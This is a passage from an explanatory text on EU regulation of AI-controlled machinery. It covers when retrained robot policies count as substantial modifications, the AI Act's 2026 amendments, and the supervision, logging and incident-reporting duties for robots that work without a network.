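These special rules don't apply to a driving policy outside the safety function, but the general rules do. Errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and neither must a lost connection in a wireless control system. An autonomous mobile machine must also work in a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles around it, or both. The manufacturer can assess compliance with these requirements itself, but needs evidence such as the scanner's required performance level.

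### Retrained policies and other software changes

Under European Union rules, a software change counts as a substantial modification if it meets three conditions, regardless of how many weights or lines of code it alters. The original maker must not have foreseen or planned it, it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and it must require either a new guard or protective device that involves changing the safety control system, or additional measures for stability or mechanical strength.

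| Change to a warehouse robot | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The maker installs a retrained policy that it had planned for in the original risk assessment | Not a substantial modification, but the robot must still meet the safety requirements |
| A customer installs a faster policy that needs a longer-range scanner and a changed safety controller | A substantial modification; the customer takes on the maker's duties and must have the robot assessed again or assess it |
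| A customer installs a policy that drops more boxes but needs no new guard or structural protection | Probably not a substantial modification, although the robot is less safe |

The third case shows a weakness in the definition, which depends on the remedy as well as the risk. A careful operator would repeat the regression tests after any retraining, however the law classifies it. Private owners who modify a robot for their own use do not take on the manufacturer's duties.

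The robot must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to its software or settings. A log of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload. The log would help an investigator find out which policy was running, if the maker includes the policy's weights in the recorded version.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

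The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added its own requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, instead moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, including those on classification and real-world testing. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, this means that a maker does not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the Act.

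The duties themselves will return through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules on:

- risk management, training data and technical documentation;
- logging, information for users and human oversight;
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- quality management, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

These additions have to apply by 2 August 2028, about a year and a half after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. In the meantime, the general machinery requirements still apply. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers without a harmonised standard to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and also consider the state of science and technology. A high-risk system that follows harmonised standards written for the AI Act will also be presumed to meet the corresponding machinery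 requirements until machinery has its own harmonised standards.

The AI Act's new duties will cover only high-risk systems. For machinery, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component or a product in its own right and the law requires a third-party safety assessment of the product. Because the meaning of "self-evolving" is unclear, it is also unclear whether a frozen person detector needs this assessment. If it doesn't, it may also avoid the AI Act's requirements.

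The two laws also define a safety component differently. Under the amended AI Act, a component qualifies if its purpose is to reduce risk or if its failure would endanger people or property. A humanoid's walking policy could qualify because the robot might fall on someone. Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component has a protective purpose, is sold separately, and isn't needed for the machine to work. A built-in walking policy doesn't fit that description. It would probably not be high-risk unless an authority decided that staying upright was a safety function and that the policy was self-evolving.

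The amended AI Act sets quality criteria for training, validation and test datasets "whenever such data sets are used". A policy trained by reinforcement learning entirely in a simulator may have no such datasets. The Commission could instead ask for evidence about the simulator, which the extended AMLAS method calls for, but the amendments don't require this.

### Machines that cannot report from the field

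The Machinery Regulation's supervisory function is the hardest provision to meet for a robot that works without a network. "Where relevant", an autonomous mobile machine must send information to a remote supervisor, who can stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and warn of danger. If the function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate.

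Read strictly, this rule would stop a robot whenever it entered a tunnel without a signal. But the regulation also defines supervision as "non permanent", which suggests the supervisor needn't watch all the time. A maker could argue that the supervisory function stays active during a short dropout, or that remote supervision isn't relevant inside a locked and empty area. The regulation doesn't specify how long a dropout may last or when supervision is relevant. It also requires the machine's own control system to perform its safety functions even when a supervisor gives orders, which helps with safety but doesn't resolve this question.

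Self-evolving control systems with varying levels of autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them "at all times" to keep them safe. Updating by cable would meet the correction requirement for a robot in a workshop, but it is unclear whether it would for one that nobody can reach for a month.

These systems must also record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. The regulation does not specify how detailed the data must be or where the maker must store it. A robot that runs 50 hours a week and logs 200 megabytes an hour produces about 520 gigabytes a year. Adding uncompressed camera images at 100 gigabytes an hour raises this to about 260 terabytes, far more than most robots could store. A robot could instead save only short recordings around each safety stop, but these would be lost if it sank or burned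 before anyone copied them.

Incident reporting has a similar gap. The AI Act normally gives a provider up to 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, and the Commission has to reflect the Act's reporting rules in the new machinery requirements. But if a robot injures someone in a remote mine and nobody tells the maker, the maker may not find out until a technician reads the robot's log months later. Neither law sets a maximum time between log readings. Until the Commission sets one, makers can choose their own interval, state it in the robot's instructions, and program the robot to stop work safely when a reading is overdue.
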